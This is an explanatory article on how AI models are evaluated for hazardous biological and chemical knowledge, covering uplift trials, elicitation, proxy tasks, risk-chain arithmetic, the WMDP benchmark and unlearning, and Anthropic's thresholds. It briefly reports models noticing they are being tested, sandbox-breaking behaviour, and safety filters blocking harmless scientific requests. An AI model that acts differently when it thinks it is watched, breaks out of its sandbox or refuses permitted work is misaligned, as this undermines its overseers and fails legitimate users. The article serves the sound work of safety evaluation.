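# Testing AI models for hazardous knowledge: the choice of tasks and the release of test materials

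## What these tests measure and why they use stand-ins

*Hazardous knowledge* is information that would materially help a person cause harm on a large scale, for example with a pathogen or a toxic chemical. Researchers test AI models, mostly large language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, to find out whether they could give someone this kind of help. Most of this work has focused on biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces the concern to a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which chatbots took no more than an hour to name candidate pandemic pathogens and suggest how someone might acquire them. The large developers now test new models before release and use the results to help decide who may use each model and for what.

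Most of the knowledge at issue is *dual-use*, meaning it has both beneficial and harmful uses. Dawn Bloxwich, whose team at Google DeepMind investigates suspicious use of the company's models, points out in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* that the information needed to make a bioweapon is also used to make antidotes and vaccines. A tester therefore cannot treat all knowledge of virology as dangerous.

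### Knowledge, willingness and uplift

Suppose the worrying skill were baking sourdough bread. A researcher could ask a model why a loaf collapsed and grade the answer, which would measure what the model *knows*. She could ask it for a recipe and note whether it complies or refuses, which would measure its *willingness*. Or she could have two groups of first-time bakers each make bread, one with the model and one with only the internet, and compare the loaves. This would measure *uplift*, or how much better people do at a task with a model than with the tools they already had.

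A model's knowledge, its willingness to answer and the uplift it gives users can vary independently. A model may know a great deal but refuse every request, or answer everything but know little. Even with perfect instructions, a novice may fail, because laboratory work, like baking, relies heavily on *tacit knowledge*, practical know-how that people learn by doing and seldom write down. Reading the results takes training too. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, the writer, who holds a doctorate in neuroscience, looked up a half-remembered protein in the database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, and understood little of the entry. Early sceptics argued that chatbots only repeat what a search engine would find. Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, replies in the same article that typing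 a question and getting a synthesis is starkly different from hunting for the pieces oneself and probably failing.

Willingness is the least stable of these properties, because a developer can change it without changing what the model knows. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a set of 542 prompts, sorted into three tiers of risk, that the organisation uses to track refusals over time. SecureBio had found that the same model can respond differently to the same prompts on different days.

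Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, define uplift as enabling people "to perform better than with internet-only resources", so measuring it requires human participants. Chan and colleagues use the word more loosely, for the ability of AI systems to do complex research faster and with less human expertise, which a researcher could measure without recruiting anyone. Uplift in the stricter sense can be expressed as performance with the model divided by performance without it. If novices answer 10 questions in 100 correctly with a search engine and 30 with a model, the ratio is 3. It is also 3 if they go from 1 to 3, so the ratio means little without the baseline. A good score on written questions also does not guarantee uplift in the laboratory. In a randomised trial with 153 participants, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve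 novices' completion of laboratory tasks.

### Elicitation

A model may score low because it lacks the ability or because the tester failed to bring it out. *Elicitation* is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through prompting, tools or further training. Weak elicitation understates what the model can do, so testers do better to treat a score as a lower limit on its ability than as an upper limit, at least until they have tried hard to raise the score.

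The effort put into a test can change its result. Chan and colleagues note that "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan, call other programs and act on what they return, can make a system more capable than the model alone. They also describe Evo 2, a model trained on DNA sequences instead of prose. Its developers left the genomes of viruses known to infect humans out of the training data, but other researchers later trained the model further and gave it a modest ability of the kind the omission was meant to prevent. Testing only the original model would not have shown that this was possible.

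Refusals also make scores harder to interpret, because a model that declines a question gets the same mark as one that does not know the answer. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, deals with this by testing the model without its additional biology and cybersecurity safeguards. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same underlying model, but Mythos does not have those safeguards. Anthropic ran the risk evaluations for both products on Mythos, according to the summaries on its Transparency Hub (Anthropic, 2026).

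A newer difficulty is that models sometimes say they are probably being tested. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), the Fable and Mythos 5.2 models of November 2026 did so more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic concedes that this makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Anthropic was not referring to biology scores in particular, but a tester who wants a model's best effort has reason to worry if the model suspects a test.

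### Threat models and risk chains

No test can cover all of biology, so researchers begin with a *threat model*, a description of who might cause harm, by which steps, and where an AI model could help. The sequence of steps is called a *risk chain*. Biologists often describe their ordinary work as a cycle of design, build, test and learn. A company that wants a better baker's yeast designs a change on a computer, builds the altered yeast in the laboratory, tests how it behaves, and learns from the result before repeating the cycle. An attacker would have to do similar work and more. Chan and colleagues list the steps as information gathering, design, procurement, synthesis, testing, scale-up and potential release.

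Suppose an attack requires five steps, and an attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, independently of the others. The chance of completing all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. A model that makes one step certain raises this to about 6%, while a model that raises the chance for every step to 80% raises it to about 33%. A large improvement on one step can therefore matter less than a moderate improvement on every step, so a test of one step cannot by itself show how much a model changes the chance of completing the whole chain.

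The steps that researchers test are not always the ones where attackers fail. An article in Transformer gives the example of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that made the nerve agent sarin and released it on the Tokyo subway in 1995. The attack killed more than a dozen people, far fewer than it might have, because the cult had worked out how to make sarin but not how to deliver it effectively. According to the article, most AI evaluations cover the design and production of a pathogen in a laboratory, and Götting considers the operational side less well understood.

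How much a model helps also depends on who the attacker is. According to Chan and colleagues, lone actors would gain mainly information and troubleshooting, and would still be limited by their lack of skill. Organised groups can pool skills and equipment to turn information into capacity. Insiders already have access that gets them past many checks. State programmes start from a high baseline and may gain little in relative terms, though even a modest improvement could matter more for them. The reviewers conclude that testers should report uplift separately for each kind of user. A single number for "the risk from this model" would average over people in very different positions.

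### Why researchers avoid the direct test

Law and safety rule out the most direct test, which would be to give people a model and a laboratory, ask them to make a biological weapon, and see how far they get. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and production of such weapons, and an accident during the experiment could cause the very harm that the researchers hoped to prevent. Steph Guerra, who heads work on AI and biology at the think tank RAND, says in The Irish Times that a study to show that an AI can help build a dangerous virus is "often not possible or advisable because of clear biosafety concerns". In computer security, testers can try out capabilities in a digital environment. To detect a jump in biological capabilities, Götting says in the same article, developers would typically need slow and costly wet-lab experiments, that is, experiments with real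 cells and chemicals. Researchers therefore use a *proxy task*, a safer task whose result they take as evidence about the dangerous one. For instance, they may ask participants to carry out a common laboratory technique on a harmless organism.

The test materials are a hazard too. A test that covered every step of a weapons project, with an answer key for automatic marking, would serve as a textbook on the subject. Restricting access reduces the danger but does not remove it, because the people who write the questions, check the answers and run the models must all handle copies. Researchers therefore tend to ask about related knowledge that a capable attacker would need but that does not amount to instructions.

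Even if the questions stay secret, the results can help an attacker. Someone who read that a named model reliably solves a named difficulty would know which model to use and which part of the work to give it. Sometimes the model's output is itself hazardous. Chan and colleagues recount how researchers used a drug-discovery model to design toxic molecules instead, and within hours had tens of thousands of candidates. Somebody then had to guard the list. A good score on a benign proxy reveals much less, since it shows only that the model is good at ordinary science.

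Secrecy could in theory address the risks from releasing test materials and results, but testing a model on a real weapons task would still involve a weapons experiment. Evaluators therefore use a safe task as a proxy and infer from it how the model would perform on the dangerous one. They can't check that inference by running the dangerous task.

### Benchmarks and the hazards of publishing them

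A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Anyone can download the questions and answers of a *public benchmark*. The best-known one in this field is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP). The owners of a *closed benchmark* share the questions or the answers only with approved parties. A *synthetic benchmark* uses machine-written, fictional or deliberately harmless material in place of hazardous material. For example, a tester might invent a plant disease and the rules by which it spreads, then ask a model to work out how to stop it. The answers would show something about the model's reasoning without teaching anyone about a real disease.

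Publishing a test lets outsiders check it, but also makes *contamination* more likely, meaning that test items end up in a model's training data. A model that has been trained on the questions scores higher without knowing more about the subject. Contamination inflates scores and weak elicitation lowers them, so a published score may be too high or too low.

An *information hazard* is a risk of harm from spreading true information. For example, a neighbourhood newsletter could help a burglar by accurately reporting that the Smiths keep a spare key under the flowerpot. An *attention hazard* is a risk of harm from pointing people to a danger, even without giving details. If the newsletter only urged residents to stop hiding keys in the garden, it might still prompt a burglar to search gardens. Test designers can remove much of the information hazard by deleting the answers from a question set,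 but the choice of topics can still draw attention to what experts find worrying.

### Who runs the tests, and what hangs on them

Developers do much of the testing themselves and often bring in specialists; The Irish Times names SecureBio and Red Queen Bio. Governments have also built their own testing capacity. The UK AI Security Institute was one of three outside bodies that tested the model behind Fable and Mythos 5.2 before release. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), Guerra recounts building up the US federal government's ability to test models for national security risks at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Britain has since added an AI Biosecurity Lab, with £100 million of public money and, according to Hindustan Times, up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic.

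Developers use the results to decide on safeguards, and they have tended to act before they had proof. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of protections, called AI Safety Level 3, because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous uplift. The model's *System card*, the document that accompanies its release, lists uplift trials, expert probing and virology questions among the evidence. Two months later OpenAI similarly rated its ChatGPT agent "High" in biology as a precaution. This is a sensible way to use proxies, because a model that fails easy stand-in tasks after a serious attempt at elicitation probably cannot do the hard real one, while a model that passes them may or may not be able to.

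Anthropic now uses two thresholds. A model reaches CB-1 if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns novel weapons, which require rare expertise. Anthropic writes that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model reaches CB-1, and it treats its recent models as if they do. It tests some models in more depth than others. For the small Claude Haiku 5.5, it used only automated tests, with no human experts or participants, reasoning that the model was not at the frontier.

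CB-2 has proved harder to apply. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross the threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. Anthropic then revised the threshold, and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the change. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" such attackers and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. A model that gives significant uplift fits the old wording rather well, though the new wording may describe the danger better. "Threshold not crossed" therefore means something different before and after August.

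The most recent decision, on Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, was again that the model did not meet CB-2. The blogger thezvi quotes the evidence from the system card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Participants worked through two scenarios with the model, one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and one on rare earths, and 27 of the 32 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions unaided would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overrated the novelty of small variations on existing work. The blogger agrees with the decision but fairly complains that nobody has made clear what higher number would have changed it. The participants' statements are also weaker evidence of uplift than a comparison with people who lacked the model would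 be.

Test results can affect a model's restrictions even when it falls below a threshold. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both fall short of CB-2, but Anthropic restricts dual-use biology research only on Opus, which it rates well above Sonnet in this area. Such restrictions also affect legitimate scientists. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic reduced by about 85% the number of biology requests that its Fable 5 model blocked, because the filters were stopping too much harmless work, though it still barred virology and toxicology. A month later, the company announced that it had blocked scientists who had used Claude, in its words, "in ways that could support biological weapons development" (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).

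## How a stand-in task is chosen and what it can prove

Developers restrict or release models partly on the results of stand-in tasks, so the choice of task matters. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) proposes that the developer first name the harm to rule out, then describe how it could come about, then pick stand-in tasks, and only then decide how to run the test. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable; the aviation and nuclear industries already use them. The template deals with hacking, but the same order suits biology. Testers who start from the tasks tend to use whatever is available. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in AI testing, cites a finding that 27% of benchmarks relied at least partly on this kind of convenience sampling.

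### Which harm comes first

No one can test for every accident or crime that biology makes possible. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues argue that testers should begin with capabilities that could help cause a pandemic, or a similar event among animals or plants. Toxins and diseases that do not pass from person to person can hurt many people, but the harm stops by itself, while a transmissible disease keeps spreading after its release. They acknowledge that this priority departs from ordinary biosafety practice, which pays more attention to smaller, more common accidents.

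A formula in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) helps explain the priority. It sets risk equal to N × P × H, where N is the number of attacks per year, P the chance that an attack succeeds at every step, and H the expected casualties if it does. In an invented example, ten small attacks a year, each with a 1% chance of success and ten casualties, give one expected casualty per year. One attempt per decade at something far worse, with a 0.01% chance of success and a million casualties, gives ten. The rare event poses the greater risk, but the order would reverse if any one of its three figures were more than ten times too high, and nobody has good data for them.

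Pannu and colleagues also want testers to examine capabilities instead of working from a list of dangerous pathogens. Biologists increasingly use parts of one organism to give new traits to another, so a list of species can miss the danger and create a false sense of security. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, adds that asking whether a model helps with "bioweapons planning" is too vague. It recommends asking whether the model makes large-scale harm more likely, whatever the user intends, so that accidents are covered too. Focusing on capabilities is also practical, because testers can often examine a capability on a harmless organism.

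Goemans and colleagues instead advise testing the "easiest" routes to harm, those that demand the least skill, because a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to help with harder ones. A tester can follow both rules by choosing a pandemic as the harm and then testing the least demanding route to it. But a model's inability to help with one harm does not show that it cannot help with another. A model that cannot help someone start a pandemic might still help someone misuse a known toxin, which is easier.

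### Which step to test

Researchers divide the risk chain in different ways. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) has five stages, from ideation to release. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) has six, with separate stages for design and building. The boundaries are partly a matter of convention. If a tester splits a step with a 10% chance of success into two equally difficult steps, each has about a 32% chance, but the attack is no easier. The number of steps tested, such as three out of five, therefore does not measure how much of the difficulty a test covers.

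It makes more sense to look for a step that attackers cannot avoid and at which they now often fail. A model can improve their chances at a step by a factor of 1.1 at most if they already succeed 90% of the time, but by up to a factor of 10 if they succeed only 10% of the time. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* takes a similar approach when it tests a skill from the building stage, where technical execution is often the main barrier.

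Sources disagree about how much the easier, informational steps matter. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, even very large uplift on these steps may hardly raise the chance of a completed attack while the physical steps remain very hard. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), which concerns a protein-design model, answers a similar argument with a 2020 mathematical analysis by Sandberg and Nelson. If a small share of attackers and events accounts for most of the risk (a "power law"), making several steps easier in effect shortens the chain. The paper judges that ESM3 could ease four of seven steps, but describes this judgement as subjective.

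Both sides can be right, because a large relative increase in risk can be a small absolute one. Doubling the chance of success at any one step doubles the chance of completing the attack, however hard the other steps are, but if the chance of completing it was one in a million, it is still only two in a million. The physical steps may also become easier. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* expects that automated laboratories and DNA synthesis could turn some physical obstacles into informational ones, so testers will have to revisit their choice of step.

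Evaluators can also test several steps. Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues recommend in *ABC-Bench* (2026) that tasks together cover a risk chain, but they acknowledge that their own three tasks leave gaps. Even a full set of separate tests could miss something. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that a general-purpose AI agent and a specialised biological tool may together have abilities that neither shows alone.

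### Written and tacit knowledge

Test designers next decide whether the step depends on written knowledge. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) lists expertise and tacit knowledge among the most important historical barriers to biological weapons. A test made only of textbook facts would therefore omit much of what has hindered attackers.

The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to test tacit knowledge with multiple-choice questions, made with the company Gryphon Scientific. Some questions are meant to be obscure to anyone who does not work in the field or know whom to ask. Others concern troubleshooting, and only people who have tried the procedure themselves should know the answers. Experts answering by consensus scored 80%, and the 80th percentile among individuals with doctorates was 63%. In August 2025, every model OpenAI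 tested scored above 63%, but none scored above 80%.

Such questions measure only the tacit knowledge that an expert can put into words. An experienced baker can write that the dough was too wet, and a model can learn to give the same answer. But a novice who reads it still has to recognise wet dough by touch. A high score suggests that the model could tell a novice what went wrong, provided the novice can describe the problem.

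### How close to come, and how to score

A task that closely resembles the dangerous step usually gives better evidence but is also more dangerous. Pannu and colleagues describe this problem for models that design biological molecules. Nobody knows whether a new design works until someone makes it, and making a dual-use design risks an accident. The US government has therefore asked for "peaceful proxy" evaluations, which ideally would measure the capability accurately while minimizing the risk of an accident. Written tests involve a similar compromise. The WMDP questions, for example, cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge instead of the hazardous knowledge itself.

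A stand-in task's distance from the hazard matters less if the tester only wants reassurance. *Safety Cases* (2024) suggests that a developer could ask a model basic questions about the subject instead of testing whether it can develop a weapon. Failure on these questions would still be reassuring, and basic questions give away less than advanced ones. But capable models pass easy tests, and a test that every model passes cannot distinguish the dangerous ones. Testers then have to use harder tasks, which tend to lie closer to the hazard. A working group at the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI, 2026) plans to examine whether published biology tests still distinguish between models as they improve, and whether the stand-in tasks measure what their designers intended.

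The tester must also decide how to interpret a model's score. Goemans and colleagues would compare it with the performance of people working without a model. In their hacking example, the tester wants to know whether a model raises a "technical non-expert" to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", and so needs to know how well each would do with only an internet search. Experiments are the best way to find out, although volunteers may not share the motives and constraints of real attackers.

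Pannu and colleagues want developers to set the threshold, and decide what they will do if a model crosses it, before they see the results. Otherwise a developer could see the score first and then decide that it was acceptable. Goemans and colleagues warn that commercial pressure may also lead evaluators to pick tasks on which the model does badly, and suggest that outsiders validate the selection. The Frontier Model Forum observes that capability thresholds are easier to measure than risk thresholds, but are a less direct guide to risk.

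### Why failure tells more than success

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) state in *Declare and Justify* that failure at a proxy task is reassuring only if success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. For example, a learner who cannot steer around an empty car park cannot drive across London. Success at the proxy does not show that a model can do the dangerous task, just as a learner who can steer around the car park may or may not be able to drive across London.

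The condition can fail in two ways. First, the proxy may be harder than the real step. Many people who drive across London every day would fail a test of parking in a very tight space. Second, there may be another route to the goal. Someone who cannot drive a manual car can still drive an automatic, and an attacker may succeed without the skill the tester chose. Barnett and Thiergart write that evaluators can rule this out only if they understand the routes to harm as well as the attackers do.

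Failing a proxy test can be much stronger evidence than passing it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model can perform a dangerous step. Models with this ability pass the proxy 95% of the time. Models without it still pass half the time, because the proxy is easier than the real step. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability falls from 20% to about 2%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 32%. If poor elicitation means that a capable model passes only 60% of the time, a failure lowers the chance only to about 17%.

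Poor elicitation can hide much of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, give an example from computer security. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. With better scaffolding from another project, it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. They therefore hold that no test can set an upper limit on a model's capability.

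For misuse by people, however, they accept a more modest standard, under which evaluators need to find only what an attacker could get out of the model. Evaluators can gain an advantage over attackers by testing a version without safety training or by training the model further on the task. They lose most of this advantage if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or someone steals them.

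Goemans and colleagues propose that testers work harder to draw out a model's abilities when the expected attackers are more sophisticated. For the most sophisticated attackers, they recommend improving the prompts, tools and training until the gains dwindle, then having independent reviewers read the records. *Safety Cases* also recommends further training as a check for hidden abilities, but acknowledges that researchers do not yet understand well when this works. Whether testers have done enough to draw out a model's abilities therefore remains a matter of judgement.

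A high score needs different checks. Chan and colleagues warn that some tests of models that read genetic sequences contain shortcuts, so a model may get the answers right by noticing something as simple as the length of a sequence. Testers should confirm that the score holds up without such clues. Even a score that reflects real knowledge shows only one part of a hazardous capability. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, states that higher accuracy on WMDP's chemistry questions does not by itself demonstrate an operational capability to make chemical weapons.

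### An invented chain of five steps

Imagine an attack with five necessary steps, each independent of the others. Testers have studied two of them and found that an attacker with the model completes each one 90% of the time. Nobody has tested the other three, each of which the attacker completes 10% of the time. The chance of completing the whole attack is 0.9² × 0.1³, or about 0.08%, even though a newspaper could truthfully report that attackers with the model succeed 90% of the time on every step tested.

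That is only reassuring if the 10% is right. The table keeps the test results the same and changes the untested steps.

| Chance of success at each untested step | Chance of completing all five steps |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.00008% |
| 10% | 0.08% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 90% | 59% |

By contrast, if the model made the two tested steps certain, the original 0.08% would rise only to 0.1%, so measuring those steps better would add very little. Repeated attempts matter much more. If a step has a 10% chance of success, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once. If this holds for all three untested steps, the chance of completing the attack is about 22%.

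The assumption of independence matters just as much. Suppose one attacker in ten always completes all three untested steps, and the other nine never complete any. The average success rate for each of these steps is still 10%, but the chance that a randomly chosen attacker completes all five steps is 0.9² × 0.1, or about 8%, which is a hundred times the original figure. If instead nobody who completes one of the untested steps can complete another, the chance is zero. The average for each step can be the same in all three cases, so the averages alone can't show which case is true.

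Real steps are unlikely to be independent. People who are good at one laboratory task are often good at others, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) assumes that language models' abilities are generally correlated across domains too. One step can also affect the next. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) notes that treating every step as either a success or a failure is a strong assumption, because a partial failure may make a later step harder.

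*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines each step's probability as the chance of success for attackers who have completed all the earlier steps, so it does not need to assume that the steps are independent. Multiplying these probabilities gives the exact chance of completing every step. They are hard to measure because a tester would need to study the later steps among people who had completed the earlier ones, and a trial with ordinary volunteers does not do this.

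Researchers multiply such probabilities in practice. *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (2025) describes a method that breaks a model's written instructions into steps, estimates each step's chance of success from the 20 most similar steps in a reference set, and multiplies those estimates. The result covers only the building phase of an attack, not what comes before or after.

### Predicting from safe tasks to dangerous ones

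All these inferences depend on *predictive validity*, which is how well a proxy score predicts performance on the task of real concern. Researchers often assume it without checking. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to check it.

One proposed method rates every task on the same set of features, so that each task is a point in a common space and similar tasks lie close together. The example given has 18 features. Four concern the thinking involved, such as its complexity; six concern fields of knowledge, such as chemistry; four concern resources, such as tools; and four concern risk, such as how far the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. A formula turns the ratings of two tasks into a similarity score, giving some features more weight than others.

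Researchers would have to show that a proxy predicts performance on nearby tasks before they extend its result to a distant one. For example, a baking researcher might check that skill with rolls predicts skill with baguettes before she made claims about croissants. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as the standard. R² is the share of the variation in results that a prediction accounts for, and "out-of-sample" means researchers calculate it on data they did not use to build the prediction.

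This would be better than asserting that two tasks are alike, but the standard is low. At an R² of 0.25, the typical error is only about 13% smaller than if the researcher ignored the proxy and always guessed the average. The paper's appendix uses a different, lower threshold: a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy and uplift on the target, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06.

The appendix also works through an example with invented numbers. The proxy task is to design a procedure for making a harmless protein, and the target is to write a plan for acquiring dual-use materials. Their similarity is 0.78, which gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. But with the same invented coefficients, a proxy with no similarity to the target would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The similarity formula also needs work, because a task compared with itself can score well above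 1 when the weights are equal and add up to one. Vaccaro and colleagues present all this as an illustration and say that the details have yet to be tested, so the 88% is neither a finding nor evidence that such proxies work.

A better formula would not solve the main problem, which is that a proxy can be validated only when its target is safe enough to test. Validation means measuring uplift on both tasks and checking whether the results correlate. In the worked example, the proxy and the target differ by at most 0.2 on each of the 14 features that describe thinking, knowledge and resources. They differ by between 0.4 and 0.6 on the four risk features, and these larger differences are what make the proxy safe.

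Researchers can therefore collect data only on the safer tasks, and any claim about the dangerous ones is an extrapolation. The extrapolation might be right, especially if both kinds of task require the same skills and differ only in purpose, but more data from safe tasks would not confirm it. The framework is still useful for ruling out bad proxies, because a proxy that cannot predict performance even on similar safe tasks gives no grounds for predicting performance on a weapons task.

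Vaccaro and colleagues would also use regression to predict uplift for new models from their benchmark scores, and run trials with people only for spot checks and worrying forecasts. This would be much faster than repeating a full trial for every release. It would work only if the relation between scores and uplift in older models also held for newer ones.

### The cost of a miss

A trial can raise a false alarm or miss a real danger. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that a miss is worse, because it could let a malicious person cross a catastrophic threshold. They would therefore recruit enough participants to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters for safety. They would also correct leniently for multiple comparisons. Researchers who make many comparisons usually require stronger evidence for each, to avoid mistaking chance results for real effects, but a strict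 correction can also hide real effects.

A trial that finds "no significant difference" would not count as evidence of safety under these rules, since it may have had too few participants to detect an effect. The developer would have to run an equivalence test to determine whether the data are precise enough to show that any effect lies within limits set in advance.

The paper's example of the smallest uplift that matters, a fivefold improvement, is hard to reconcile with this caution. The highest ratio in its table of earlier studies is 2.5. If a model doubled an attacker's chance of success at each of five independent steps, it would multiply the chance of a completed attack by 32. A trial of one step that was just large enough to detect a fivefold effect could easily miss that doubling.

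They recommend the highest level of scrutiny when nobody succeeds without the model and some people succeed with it, which makes the uplift ratio infinite. That is sensible, but in a small trial the unaided group may score zero by chance. If a quarter of unaided novices could do a task, a group of ten would still have no successes about 6% of the time.

Vaccaro and colleagues do not say how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, but a developer needs to know this to decide how to act on a proxy result. If M is the harm from a miss and F is the harm from unnecessary precautions, precautions are worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds F/(F + M). If a miss is nine times as harmful, the cut-off is 10%. In the earlier invented example, precautions would then be needed for a model that passed the proxy (a 32% chance of being dangerous) and for one that failed after poor elicitation (17%),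 but not for one that failed after thorough elicitation (2%).

False alarms also do harm. Anthropic's filters, for example, blocked harmless requests from scientists, and Pannu and colleagues want testing to work like "a scalpel rather than an ax". But for a possible pandemic, a ratio of nine to one looks far too low. If a miss were 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the cut-off would fall to 1%, and even the model that failed after thorough elicitation would need precautions. No result from that proxy could then justify removing them, so the developer would need a better test.

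## Public question sets

In early 2024 most tests of hazardous knowledge were private, so outsiders could not improve them, and developers ran them by hand on a few narrow scenarios. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argued that these limits held back research on measuring and reducing the danger. They released the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions that anyone can download. It is still the main attempt to publish a test of this kind.

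The set contains 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote them at a cost of more than $200,000, or roughly $55 a question. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would score about 25%, and a computer can mark the test without an expert.

Li and colleagues also wanted WMDP to serve research on *unlearning*, which means training a model further so that it loses particular knowledge and keeps the rest. Researchers need a test they can run before and after this training. This second purpose explains why WMDP favours knowledge of attack over knowledge of defence, since making a model unlearn biosafety procedures would harm legitimate users.

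### Near the hazard

Li and colleagues, who designed WMDP, sort knowledge into three levels of hazard, coloured green, yellow and red. Green is general science, such as the fact that mitochondria are the powerhouse of the cell. Yellow includes specialised knowledge such as expert-level virology. Red is the knowledge an attacker would most want, such as instructions for making a weapon. WMDP contains only yellow questions. Li and colleagues hope that a model's score on these questions indicates how much red knowledge it has, and that training a model to forget yellow knowledge will also remove the red while leaving the green.

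A yellow question can concern a precursor, a neighbour or a component of the red knowledge. Li and colleagues give an example of each. Published research on enhancing known pathogens is a precursor to developing new ones. In chemistry, questions on a single topic range from harmless to sensitive, so the question writers looked for neighbours close to the boundary between the two. A cyberweapon has several working parts, and the writers asked about each part separately.

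If a model fails at a necessary component of a hazardous task, that is reassuring, because it can't do the whole task without it, just as a baker who can't keep a starter alive can't make sourdough. Failure at a neighbouring task is weaker evidence, since plenty of people who bake sourdough have never made brioche. A single biology score mixes these kinds of question.

The biology questions follow a risk chain from the idea for an attack, through the cycle of design, building, testing and learning, to release. Like Pannu and colleagues, Li and colleagues concentrate on diseases that could cause a pandemic. The questions cover release the least. Some questions about past attacks touch on it, but the designers added nothing further on releasing pandemic agents because they considered the information too sensitive. This may be a serious gap, since delivery was the step at which Aum Shinrikyo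 fell short with sarin, but it is hard to see how a public test could fill it.

### Screening

At least two experts from different organisations checked every question for quality. For safety, Li and colleagues asked experts to flag anything that looked sensitive, and removed each flagged question immediately. Most concerns were about biology and chemistry, so two more experts examined every question in those subjects. Lawyers then reviewed the set for compliance with US export controls, which cover some technical information as well as goods.

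This work is careful but has limits. The first group of experts applied their own ideas of risk rather than a common standard, and the computer-security questions went through only that round. Checking questions one at a time also cannot show what they reveal together. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use". That possibility bears on whether anyone should publish such sets.

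The biology questions draw on a collection of research papers that the team also used for unlearning. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the collection contains 24,453 documents. The questions are public, but researchers must apply for access to the collection.

The public set has also changed since its release. *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety's announcement of the first version, lists 4,157 questions. The version that Li and colleagues published at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year has 489 fewer. Anyone comparing scores needs to know which version each researcher used.

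### The withheld questions

Screening left the team with biology questions that were too hazardous to publish but could still be used to test models privately. The team could therefore check whether scores on the safe questions track scores on more dangerous ones. Designers of stand-in tasks can seldom do this.

Li and colleagues' unlearning method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), trains a model until text on the hazardous topics scrambles its internal signals while ordinary text has its usual effect. They trained on the research papers for biology and did not use the questions themselves for any topic. The table gives three models' percentage scores before and after unlearning. The last three columns come from MMLU, a general exam covering 57 subjects.

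| Model | WMDP biology | Virology | College biology | All of MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

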